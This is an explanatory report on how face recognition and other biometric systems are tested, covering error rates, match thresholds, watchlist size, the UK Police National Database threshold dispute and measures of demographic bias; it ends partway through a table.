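# Audit evidence in the purchase, accreditation and suspension of biometric systems

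## How biometric systems are tested and where governments ask for the results

Biometric systems recognise people by measuring physical or behavioural traits, such as the face, fingerprints, iris or voice. Governments use them at passport gates, in applications for identity documents, and in police searches for suspects. All of these systems make mistakes, and governments increasingly want test results showing how many and what kind before they buy a system, license it or allow its use to continue. Most of these demands concern face recognition, so testing terms are easiest to learn from that example.

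### From a face to a score

The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in a picture, then crops, straightens and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. A feature extractor, now a neural network that the developer has trained on many labelled photographs, turns those pixels into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator takes two templates and calculates a similarity score, a single number that measures how close they are.

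Two photographs of the same person never produce quite the same template, because light, pose, expression and camera noise vary. A face comparison therefore can't require an exact match, as a password check does. Instead, the system scores how similar the templates are and reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Two photographs that score 0.71, for example, match at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.8.

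Each developer has its own scale for similarity scores, according to the National Academies. Many scales run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, but one runs from 0 to 19,000 and another from 2 to 3, and no standard governs what the numbers mean. A score of 0.71 therefore does not mean a 71% chance that two images show the same person, and a rule requiring "a similarity of at least 90%" would hold different vendors to quite different levels of strictness. A low score can result from comparing two different people, or from comparing two photographs of the same person when one is blurred.

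### One record or many

Verification (1:1) compares one face with one stored record to check a claimed identity. A passport gate does this when it compares the traveller with the passport photograph. Identification (1:N) searches one face against a database or watchlist of N records, as a police camera does when it looks for wanted people among passers-by. Using the terms of *FRVT 2002*, Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) showed that verification is a watchlist search with N=1. The size of N matters a great deal in practice because each extra record adds another chance of a false match.

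The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tests face recognition for the police and the Home Office. NPL (2025) describes two settings that an operator can usually change in a 1:N search: the match threshold and the number of candidates returned. Police who scan a crowd rely on the threshold, because an alert may send an officer towards somebody. Detectives with a still from a security camera usually set no threshold, so the system returns the most similar photographs in the database, whether or not the right person is in it. A human examiner then looks through them.

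The length of that list can determine whether a search counts as a success. The National Academies describe a heavily blurred photograph that NIST, the US standards institute, ran against a database of 12 million people. One algorithm ranked the right person sixteenth and another forty-second, so both searches would succeed if the examiner looked at fifty candidates but fail if the examiner looked at only ten.

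### The error rates

The definitions below follow ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests. The examples are invented.

| Rate | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR), for 1:1 | The share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as a match | A tester compares 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people and the system reports 10 matches. FMR is 0.01%. |
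| False non-match rate (FNMR), for 1:1 | The share of comparisons of the same person that the system wrongly rejects | A gate compares 2,000 travellers with their own passports and rejects 30. FNMR is 1.5%. |
| True positive identification rate (TPIR), for 1:N | The share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person | 200 volunteers on a watchlist walk past a camera and the system picks out 178 of them correctly. TPIR is 89%. |
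| False positive identification rate (FPIR), for 1:N | The share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone | 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist walk past and 5 of them set off an alert. FPIR is 0.05%. |

TPIR counts successes, so a higher figure is better, while the other three measures count errors. All four change with the threshold. Raising it reduces false matches and false alerts but makes the system miss more of the people it should recognise. A vendor can make either kind of error look as small as it likes by letting the other grow, so ISO/IEC require testers to report FNMR together with the FMR at the same threshold. FPIR has no use for a detective's search without a threshold, because every such search returns somebody.

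The 1:N rates also depend on the size of the database. If a single comparison has a probability FMR of producing a false match, it has a probability 1 − FMR of not producing one, and N independent comparisons all stay clean with probability (1 − FMR)^N. Leaving aside pictures too poor to process, that gives

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N,

which for small values is roughly N × FMR. Take an algorithm with an FMR of one in a million, which sounds superb. With a watchlist of 1,800 people its FPIR is 0.18%. With 18,000 it is 1.8%, and with 180,000 it is 16.5%, or about one innocent passer-by in six. The formula is an approximation, because comparisons that involve the same face are not really independent, although ISO/IEC print results from one face recognition system, with databases of up to 691,282 people, that fit it fairly well. Some products use search methods that do not compare the face with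 every record in turn. Their FPIR can stay flat as the database grows, and the cost turns up elsewhere, in more missed people.

More searches also produce more false positives. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* multiplies FPIR by the number of searches to get the expected number. British police work under a national limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces, which Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* cites. The invented algorithm above would exceed that limit even with the smallest watchlist. A system can meet the limit and still produce many false alerts. According to POST, the research office of the UK Parliament, live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in England and Wales in 2024. At exactly one false alert per 1,000 faces, that would mean 4,600 false alerts in a year.

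### Why "98% accurate" means nothing by itself

A vendor who advertises 98% accuracy may mean that the system accepts 98% of genuine travellers, that 98% of its alerts are right, or that 98% of all its decisions are right. The last measure is nearly worthless. If 10 people in a crowd of 10,000 are on a watchlist, a camera that never raises an alert is right about the other 9,990, so it is 99.9% accurate even though it identifies nobody on the list and its TPIR is zero.

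Testers and police agree that a single percentage cannot state an algorithm's accuracy. Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who administered its face recognition tests, explained this in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), and Essex Police make the same point, using 98% as their example. The ISO/IEC standard discourages single-number summaries. It allows an overall figure only if the tester bases it on factors such as the consequences of each error and reports how they derived it.

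POST reports that the Metropolitan Police in London had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, at a threshold of 0.6, of which 2,067 were true, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003%. The ten false alerts were 0.5% of all alerts, while a rate of 0.0003% implies about 3.3 million scans. Both percentages are correct, but they differ by a factor of more than a thousand because one is a share of alerts and the other a share of scans. Neither is enough to calculate the true positive identification rate (TPIR), because neither includes the wanted people who walked past without an alert.

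Even a full set of rates holds only for the kind of picture tested. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches of a 12-million-person mugshot database, using photographs taken under mostly ideal conditions. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* summarises an evaluation of 503 algorithms in which 233 exceeded 99% accuracy when comparing a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph, but none did when comparing an unposed photograph with a picture from a kiosk.

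Under ISO/IEC rules, FMR and FNMR also exclude failed captures, which testers report separately as a failure-to-acquire rate. If a gate fails to capture 5% of legitimate travellers and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, its FNMR is 1%, but it turns away 5.95% of all legitimate travellers.

### Three kinds of test

A technology evaluation tests an algorithm on stored images or video. Because the images stay the same, the tester can repeat the test exactly and compare many products, provided the developers have not already seen the images. The best-known example is NIST's ongoing face recognition evaluation, FRTE, called FRVT until 2023. Vendors submit algorithms and NIST publishes their error rates. *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reports that newcomers to the 1:N part must now first meet a minimum standard in 1:1.

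In a scenario evaluation, the tester recruits people to use the system in a staged setting, such as a mock boarding gate. This tests the whole system, including the camera, the lighting and the on-screen instructions. An operational evaluation takes place where the system is actually in use, with whoever passes through. It comes closest to measuring what a government wants to know, but it is also the hardest to score because the tester often has no independent record of who those people were.

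Very low false match rates (FMRs) almost always come from tests on stored images, because supporting them takes millions of comparisons. By a rule of thumb in the ISO/IEC standard, if n independent comparisons produce no errors, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no higher than 3/n. Supporting an FMR of one in a million therefore takes three million error-free comparisons, or six million people if each comparison needs a new pair. Testers reduce the number of people needed by comparing everyone with everyone else. Photographs of 10,000 people yield nearly 50 million pairs, though the pairs overlap and so provide less information than the same number of independent pairs would. A staged trial with 500 volunteers yields only about 125,000 pairs.

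The ISO/IEC standard does not cover people who deliberately try to fool the system. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is the part of a system that detects masks, photographs, replays and similar fakes shown to the sensor. It needs separate tests, which measure the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of fakes of a given type that PAD wrongly accepts as genuine. If a tester shows a camera 200 printed photographs and PAD accepts 6, the APCER for printed photographs is 3%.

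Fingerprint, iris and voice systems also turn a sample into features, compare them and apply a threshold, so the same rates and kinds of test apply, but the problems at the sensor differ. Dry, cracked or sweaty skin and dirt on the scanner spoil fingerprints. Long eyelashes and patterned contact lenses interfere with iris recognition, while colds, background noise and poor telephone lines affect voices. Some people have no usable finger or iris. A buyer of those systems should therefore closely examine the failure-to-enrol rate, the share of people for whom the system cannot create a record.

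### Tests, audits, certificates and accreditation

Vendors and officials often use "test", "audit", "certificate" and "accreditation" interchangeably. A test produces measurements. In an audit, someone other than the developer examines a system against stated criteria. An audit may include a test, but the auditor can also check whether the police run the software at the threshold the laboratory tested, or who decides which names go on the watchlist. A certificate is a body's written statement that a product, normally one particular version of it, met a named standard. Accreditation is an authority's formal decision that a service or laboratory meets set requirements and may operate in a scheme.

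NIST FRTE tests algorithms but does not certify products. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) includes a notice that naming a product does not imply NIST's recommendation or endorsement. The label "NIST-tested" applies to every algorithm in the test, including the one that finished last.

### Where governments demand evidence

Governments ask for evidence at three points. The first is purchase. Virginia, for example, allows its police to use only face recognition products that have reached a set score in a NIST evaluation. The second is accreditation. In Australia's Digital ID scheme, providers that check faces need biometric test results before the regulator will accredit them. The third is the end of a moratorium, which suspends use for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Essex Police imposed a small moratorium on themselves when a University of Cambridge study found that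 their algorithm recognised some groups better than others, pausing deployments while they waited for NPL's results.

Some proposals would require testing to continue after a system is in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) describes a bill in the US House of Representatives, the Facial Recognition Act of 2025, under which NIST would test police systems every year for accuracy and bias.

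Anyone who designs a testing requirement must first decide which error rate to limit, how low to set the limit, and at what threshold the system must meet it. An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group, so the next decision is how large a demographic differential to accept. A demographic differential is a difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity or skin tone. The designer then chooses whether to measure these rates on stored images, in a staged trial or in the field. The designer must also decide whether to accept the vendor's own results and, if not, who appoints and pays an independent auditor and what that auditor may see.

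The requirement then needs a legal form, which can be a purchasing rule, an accreditation scheme with pass marks, or a moratorium with conditions for ending it. Software, cameras and watchlists change after the contract is signed, so the rules need to provide for retesting, monitoring and a power to suspend use. Some objections to a biometric system have nothing to do with its error rates, so whoever designs the requirement also has to work out which disputes a test result could settle.

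## Choosing the error rate and the match threshold

Changing a match threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, so whoever writes a testing requirement has to start with how each error affects people, which depends on how the system is used. The same kind of error can affect a different person when police search old photographs than when they scan a crowd.

### Who bears each error

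When a live police camera raises a false alert, an officer may stop an innocent passer-by. This happened to Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. When the camera misses a wanted person, usually nobody learns of the mistake. FPIR measures how often innocent people set off alerts, and TPIR measures how often the camera recognises wanted people.

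False matches put different people at risk when a detective searches a database for a face from a security camera image. They harm people whose photographs are already in the database, who become possible suspects. They do no harm to the unknown person in the image, as the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) points out. In Britain the database holds custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* (Wilding and Milmo) found that these include images of large numbers of people who were never charged.

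A miss in such a search means a slower investigation or an unsolved crime. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took about fourteen days without face recognition and typically minutes with it. The factsheet also gives the example of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. Police ran face recognition on footage from the bus and other cameras and arrested him within 48 hours. He was jailed for life in 2021.

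A welfare agency that checks claimants' faces online should usually worry most about false non-matches, because they lock citizens out of benefits. If a million genuine claimants use the check and the FNMR is 1.5%, the system rejects 15,000 of them. If 1,000 fraudsters each try once to pass as someone else and the FMR is 0.01%, the expected number who succeed is 0.1. Raising the threshold until FMR falls to 0.001% and FNMR doubles would reduce that number to 0.01, but lock out another 15,000 genuine claimants. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is common wherever honest users vastly outnumber impostors. Such an agency should put its tightest limit on FNMR and also count failed captures, since a claimant whose phone can't take a usable picture is locked out too. The entrance to a weapons store would need the opposite priority, because a wrongly rejected employee can call a guard,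 but admitting one stranger could be a disaster.

### Twenty wanted people in a crowd of 100,000

Police cameras also scan far more innocent people than wanted ones, which makes low error rates deceptive. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The error rates in this example come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested the algorithm on recorded video. With a watchlist of 18,000 photographs and a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, TPIR was 89% and FPIR was about 1 in 5,700.

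The camera finds 89% of the 20 wanted people, which makes about 18 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 1 in 5,700 of the other 99,980, which makes about 18 false ones. An officer who receives an alert therefore has roughly an even chance of approaching the right person, even though the system leaves more than 99.98% of innocent passers-by alone. In general,

share of alerts that are right = (W × TPIR) / (W × TPIR + I × FPIR),

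where W is the number of wanted people who pass and I the number of innocent ones. If only two wanted people had passed, with the same camera and the same settings, there would have been about 2 true alerts and still about 18 false ones.

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests a national guideline of fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces for most operations. A system at that limit would produce about 100 false alerts in this crowd alongside the same 18 true ones, so 85% of alerts would be wrong.

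Changing the threshold affects both numbers, but one much more than the other. The table applies NPL's figures for Corsight to the same crowd and the same watchlist of 18,000.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 17.3 | 5 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 17.9 | 18 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 18.3 | 53 |
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 18.8 | 120 |

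Lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 finds an extra half a wanted person, on average, and produces about 12 more false alerts, or roughly 24 for each additional person found. That ratio rises to about 70 between 55 and 50, and to about 160 between 50 and 45. A police force may think 24 false alerts acceptable if the watchlist consists of people wanted for murder, but far too many if it consists of people who missed a court date over a fine. By picking a threshold, the force implicitly decides how many false alerts it will accept to find one more wanted person, even if nobody calculates the number.

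The calculation also needs to account for how officers respond to alerts. If they compare the two pictures and dismiss half the false alerts, the number of innocent people stopped falls by half. The published rates are uncertain, because NPL recorded only seven false alerts at threshold 55, from three people, and two at threshold 60. With counts that small, the true rate could easily be half or double the published one.

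### Errors per face and errors per alert

Police forces usually quote false alerts as a share of all the faces they scan, while campaigners prefer the share of alerts that were wrong. The Metropolitan Police's *Live facial recognition helping to make the capital safer* calls a rate of 0.0003% of more than three million faces "exceptionally low". The force's ten false alerts were also a low share of its alerts, at 0.5%. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. Its error rate was therefore low as a share of faces but 100% as a share of alerts.

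British Transport Police's false alert rate was one in 330,000 faces scanned, or 0.0003%, the same as the Met's. But all of their alerts were false, compared with one in 200 of the Met's, because they had no true alerts. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations on those days, or perhaps the cameras missed them; which of these happened can't be determined from a count of alerts. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, called the figures "laughable", which is a fair judgement on whether the operation was worth running, but not on the algorithm's false positives.

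The share of alerts that are wrong can also fall without any improvement in the software. South West Londoner gives the Met's false alert rate as 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025, figures that only make sense as shares of alerts. A better algorithm or a higher threshold could produce such a fall, but so could parking the camera van where more wanted people walk past, or removing people who live far away from the watchlist. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) mentions a trial in Western Australia with nine incorrect alerts among 1.38 million scanned faces, about 1 in 153,000, and says that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the error rate.

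A buyer comparing products should limit FPIR, because the share of wrong alerts also depends on how many wanted people walk past the cameras, which the vendor can't control. A force that wants to justify a deployment should publish that share too, because its officers stop people in response to alerts. The College of Policing guideline covers only the rate per face, and its limit is loose compared with current practice. The Met's rate is 0.0003%, or about 1 in 330,000, so it could rise 300-fold and still comply.

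### What a longer watchlist costs

The guideline of 1 in 1,000 is also incomplete without a watchlist size. NPL ran the Corsight test against 180,000 photographs, far more than British police have used in live operations so far, and at threshold 55 it measured an FPIR of 0.17%, which breaches the guideline. It then scaled FPIR down in proportion to watchlist size to get the 1 in 5,700 figure, assuming that TPIR would stay about the same. The same scaling gives 1 in 57,000 for 1,800 photographs. On this basis, threshold 55 meets the guideline for watchlists of up to about 100,000 photographs and fails it for larger ones.

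A force can offset the extra false alerts from a longer list by raising the threshold. On Corsight's scale, NPL found that each increase of 3.5 points roughly halves FPIR, so a list ten times as long needs a threshold about 12 points higher to keep false alerts steady. Raising the threshold from 45 to 57 would lower TPIR by five or six percentage points. The higher threshold applies to everyone on the list, so adding thousands of minor offenders can make the system more likely to miss the dangerous people who were already there.

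The length of the list can change whether a tester judges the software equitable. In the Corsight test, Black women had the highest FPIR of any group at a threshold of 50. NPL put their rate at 0.27% for a list of 18,000, which is above the guideline, and at 0.027% for a list of 1,800, which is below it. It therefore judged the software inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one.

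### The 2018 dispute over Amazon's default setting

The best-known early argument about thresholds began in July 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, tested Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon was then selling to police. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 arrest photographs and searched it for all 535 members of Congress, leaving the threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. Rekognition matched 28 members with photographs of other people, an FPIR of 5.2%. People of colour made up nearly 40% of those false matches but only about 20% of Congress.

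Amazon objected to the setting. It said that a threshold of 80% was fine for recognising hot dogs or chairs, but that it advised police to use 99%. Amazon repeated the test at 99% with a database of more than 850,000 faces and reported no misidentifications. The ACLU answered that Amazon supplied the product with the threshold at 80% and did nothing to make police change it. The following January, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the service's best-known police customers, said that it used no threshold at all, which supported the ACLU's argument.

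Both results can be right, because they describe different settings of one product. A result of zero false matches also doesn't show how many correct matches the stricter setting would lose. The two sides disagreed about whether a test should use the setting the vendor recommends or the one customers receive and leave unchanged. A government buyer should test the setting its own staff will use, and that choice must be written down before the test begins.

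### The Police National Database

Seven years later Britain had a similar argument, but with much better data and with the police themselves moving the threshold. All UK forces share an intelligence system called the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), officers run around 25,000 face searches on it each month against about 19 million custody photographs. The search software is Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests after a 2021 upgrade found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men.

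NPL tested version 5.5 of the software for the Home Office and reported in October 2025. It used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras along with some police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Applying a threshold gave these results:

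| Threshold | TPIR, all | FPIR, all | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

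At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR averaged 2.7% but varied widely between groups. White subjects had practically no false positives, while a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a stranger about one time in ten. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but TPIR was 97.9% for Asian subjects, 91.3% for White subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. At 0.80 the three groups' TPIRs had been within a percentage point of one another. The differences in false positives at 0.80 and in TPIR at 0.90 were both statistically significant.

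The 0.85 setting deserves more attention. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false positives and lowered TPIR by 1.6 percentage points. That means 16 more misses per thousand searches for people who are in the database, and 25 fewer false leads per thousand searches for people who are not. If police photographs were as good as NPL's, 0.85 would be an easy choice for most crimes.

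### The decision to raise the threshold, and its reversal

Police chiefs had known about the problem for a year before that report. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) documents, write that the chiefs learned in September 2024 of an earlier NPL finding that the system suggested false matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which by its own count reduced the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the order the following month.

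According to the documents, the change greatly reduced the bias but "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell the journalists which threshold police use now. But the Home Office's summary puts the chance of finding a person who is in the database at over 99% "at the operational setting used by police". In NPL's table, that figure is consistent with a threshold of 0.80 or lower, where the differences in FPIR are large.

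A fall from 56% to 14% means that three-quarters of the searches that had produced leads no longer did. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered TPIR by only about seven percentage points. If police searches behaved like the test and used the same two thresholds, the share producing leads would have fallen from 56% to about 51%.

The two figures measure different things, which is part of the answer. TPIR covers only searches for people who are in the database. The police count covered all searches that returned somebody, whether the match was right or wrong. A fall in that count could therefore mean fewer suspects found or fewer false leads, as two invented examples of 1,000 searches show.

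| | If the threshold mainly removed false leads | If the threshold mainly lost true leads |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for people who are in the database | 150 | 600 |
| True leads before and after | 149, then 138 | 560, then 140 |
| False leads before and after | 411, then 2 | 0, then 0 |
| Searches with a potential match | 560, then 140 | 560, then 140 |

Both columns match the police figures exactly. In one, the forces were complaining about losing hundreds of false leads and 11 true ones, while in the other they had lost three-quarters of the suspects they would have found.

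There is evidence for each account. The size of the real database, which is over 100 times larger than NPL's, supports the account based on false leads. The formula for FPIR in a larger database would turn the 2.7% measured at threshold 0.80 into about 94%, so almost every search for a person who is not in the database would return someone. The real figure is probably lower, because the formula treats comparisons as independent and NPL's volunteers included far more women and people from ethnic minorities than police searches do. When NPL reweighted its results to match the people police arrest, the chance of a false candidate at threshold 0.70 dropped from 34% to 13%. Even so, it is quite possible that half of searches for people who are not in the database return a false lead, as the middle column of the table assumes.

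Image quality supports the other account. NPL's photographs were sharp, with the subjects' eyes open and about 200 pixels apart, and even the selfies were good. Detectives often have a blurred face from a camera above a shop door. Poor images lower the similarity scores of genuine matches, so a high threshold discards more of them. NPL warns that the threshold may need tuning to image quality. The Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on these searches in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors found users submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The stored photographs can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* describes an official review in Scotland that found a "sizeable portion" of the images collected between 2019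 and 2024 unusable for forensic face recognition.

Both things probably happened, but nobody outside the police can work out in what proportions. That would require knowing how many of the lost leads were correct. The police could estimate this by rerunning the original pictures from a few hundred solved cases at both thresholds and counting how often the culprit appeared in the results at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. They would need to include cases in which the first lead came from a source other than face recognition, because cases that face recognition solved at the lower threshold would bias the comparison in favour of that threshold.

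The lower threshold, or a similar one, still seems to be in place, judging by a newer figure. CaraComp, a vendor of face comparison software, quotes the inspectorate as counting 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56% before the threshold went up, though the inspectors may have included other databases or defined a match differently.

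### The case for the lower threshold and the case against it

The police argument is stronger than its critics tend to allow. A database search produces leads, and a lead does an innocent person no harm if a trained operator compares the two faces and rejects it. The Home Office says that the operator checks each lead first, then the investigating officer, who must also look for other evidence before acting. NPL's test partly supports this approach, since the right person ranked first in nearly every search run without a threshold. With good pictures, a threshold can only hide a correct match that the operator would have seen at the top of the list. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

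That defence works when the suspect is in the database. Otherwise, every candidate is an innocent person whom the software has picked out of 19 million photographs for looking like the suspect, and these are the hardest faces for a human to reject. A false match can also do harm without leading to an arrest, and Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after one.

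Pete Fussey, a professor who formerly reviewed the Met's use of face recognition, said that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and that false matches also waste police time. Liberty (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that police had kept using a system they knew to be biased. The APCC, the association of the elected police and crime commissioners who hold forces to account, described a "concerning in-built bias". Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the commissioners knew of no individual harmed by the bias, but attributed this more to luck than to design. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

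A low threshold is defensible when the people reading the results treat them as guesses, so the dispute depends on how well the human checks work. The inspectorate's report reflects badly on the police here. Bot Mutiny quotes its finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some acted without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases reliance on the results led to what the inspectors called inappropriate action. Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on face recognition, replied that policing remained committed to responsible use and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's possibilities.

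The Home Office has responded mainly by buying other software. It chose an algorithm from the vendor Idemia in an open competition, partly on test performance, and Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that NPL found no differences between demographic groups. The Home Office says more cautiously that the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", so the result still depends on somebody choosing one of those settings and keeping to it. Cognitec says in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that later versions of its product match more accurately and show much less bias. The police were running version 5.5 when 5.9 was available.

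### What a requirement should fix

The Police National Database would have met a requirement that "the system must be at least 99% accurate" even at the setting that caused the trouble. A usable requirement has to specify which error it limits and also limit the opposite error. For a retrospective search, it could require that, at a single threshold, the system return a false candidate in no more than 0.5% of searches for people who are not in the database and find at least 95% of the people who are (these numbers are invented).

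Similarity scales differ between products, so the rule should set the error rates and let the tester find the threshold that achieves them for each product. Once the government has chosen a product, the contract or operating policy should record its threshold and software version. If police want to search without a threshold, the rule should limit the length of the candidate list instead of the FPIR.

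Error limits should also specify a database size, which should be the largest the buyer expects to search during the contract. A force whose database grows beyond that size should have to find a new threshold before it continues searching. Scaling up results from a smaller test is acceptable as a rough guide when the error rates are tiny, as with NPL's live camera figures, but it is a poor substitute for a test when the real database is a hundred times larger.

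The pictures in the test should resemble the ones the system will work with. For the Police National Database, that would mean including real camera stills, with their bad angles and motion blur, alongside the clean photographs. The designer could also set a minimum quality for the pictures officers submit, which would bring daily use closer to the test. The drawback is that some serious crimes leave only a bad picture, and a detective will want to try it anyway.

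Police forces have a reasonable claim to some freedom to change the threshold themselves. An officer searching for an abducted child might accept fifty false leads, which would be intolerable in a shoplifting case, and could not wait weeks for a regulator's permission. But the NPCC raised a national threshold to reduce bias and lowered it again a month later, and the public learned of this from journalists over a year afterwards. The rules for live cameras are not much tighter. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* notes that the Home Office has adopted a threshold of 0.64 on NPL's recommendation, but police can still use a lower one without asking a judge.

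McConvey (2026) reports in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* that the new rules for immigration officers include accuracy thresholds. In November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promised legislation and an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could allow a senior officer to lower the threshold for a single urgent case if the officer gives a written reason. A permanent change across a force or the country should need the body's approval, and the application should include estimates of both error rates for each demographic group at the old and new thresholds.

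## Deciding how large a difference between demographic groups is acceptable

Even with estimates of both error rates for every group, an oversight body would have to decide when two groups' rates are too far apart. The answer depends heavily on how the gap is measured.

Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, cites false match rates (FMRs) from NIST's tests of an algorithm from Corsight, whose software Essex Police use. The supplier provided these rates while the force was choosing a product. At the threshold where White men had an FMR of 0.0010, or 1 in 1,000, the rate was 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0005 for White women and 0.0011 for Black women.

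### The same four rates under different formulas

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | highest rate − lowest rate | 0.0006 |
| Ratio of worst to best | highest rate / lowest rate | 2.2 |
| Worst against the average | highest rate / arithmetic mean | 1.33 |
| Worst against the geometric mean | highest rate / (e₁ × e₂ × … × e_K)^(1/K) | 1.40 |
| Gini coefficient | see below | 0.21 |

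Here e₁ to e_K are the error rates of the K groups, and the arithmetic mean is 0.000825 if all four groups count equally. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, write it as

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2K × Σᵢ eᵢ).

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all groups have the same error rate and approaches 1 when one group out of many has all the errors. It is 0.16 for the Corsight rates. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) multiplies it by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of groups, to correct for having few groups. This gives 0.21. A rule that sets a Gini limit therefore has to state the formula.

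Jennings uses the absolute difference, calls it the "bias differential" and explains it as 6 in 10,000 comparisons. The algorithm also wrongly matched Black women more than twice as often as White women, which sounds like a much larger gap. Neither figure describes police use on the street, because no force could run a watchlist at an FMR of 1 in 1,000. If a stricter threshold cut all four rates to a tenth, the difference would shrink to 6 in 100,000 while the ratio stayed at 2.2. A limit on the difference therefore partly limits how lenient the threshold can be.

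When the lowest error rate is close to zero, a trivial gap between groups produces an enormous ratio, and when it is exactly zero the ratio is undefined. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST's leading candidate in 2022 was the worst rate divided by the geometric mean of the groups' rates. This measure is steadier because it uses every group's rate, but it is still undefined if any group has no errors.

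NPL's 2026 test of Corsight's Apollo 4 software shows how much this matters. The table shows the measures calculated from the FPIRs that NPL found for six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women) with 180,000 photographs on the watchlist. Black women had the highest rate throughout.

| Threshold | Highest FPIR | Difference | Ratio | Highest / overall | Gini | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
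| 40 | 10.24% | 10.0 points | 43 | 3.5 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 45 | 5.02% | 5.0 points | none | 4.2 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 50 | 2.67% | 2.7 points | none | 5.1 | 0.84 | Yes |
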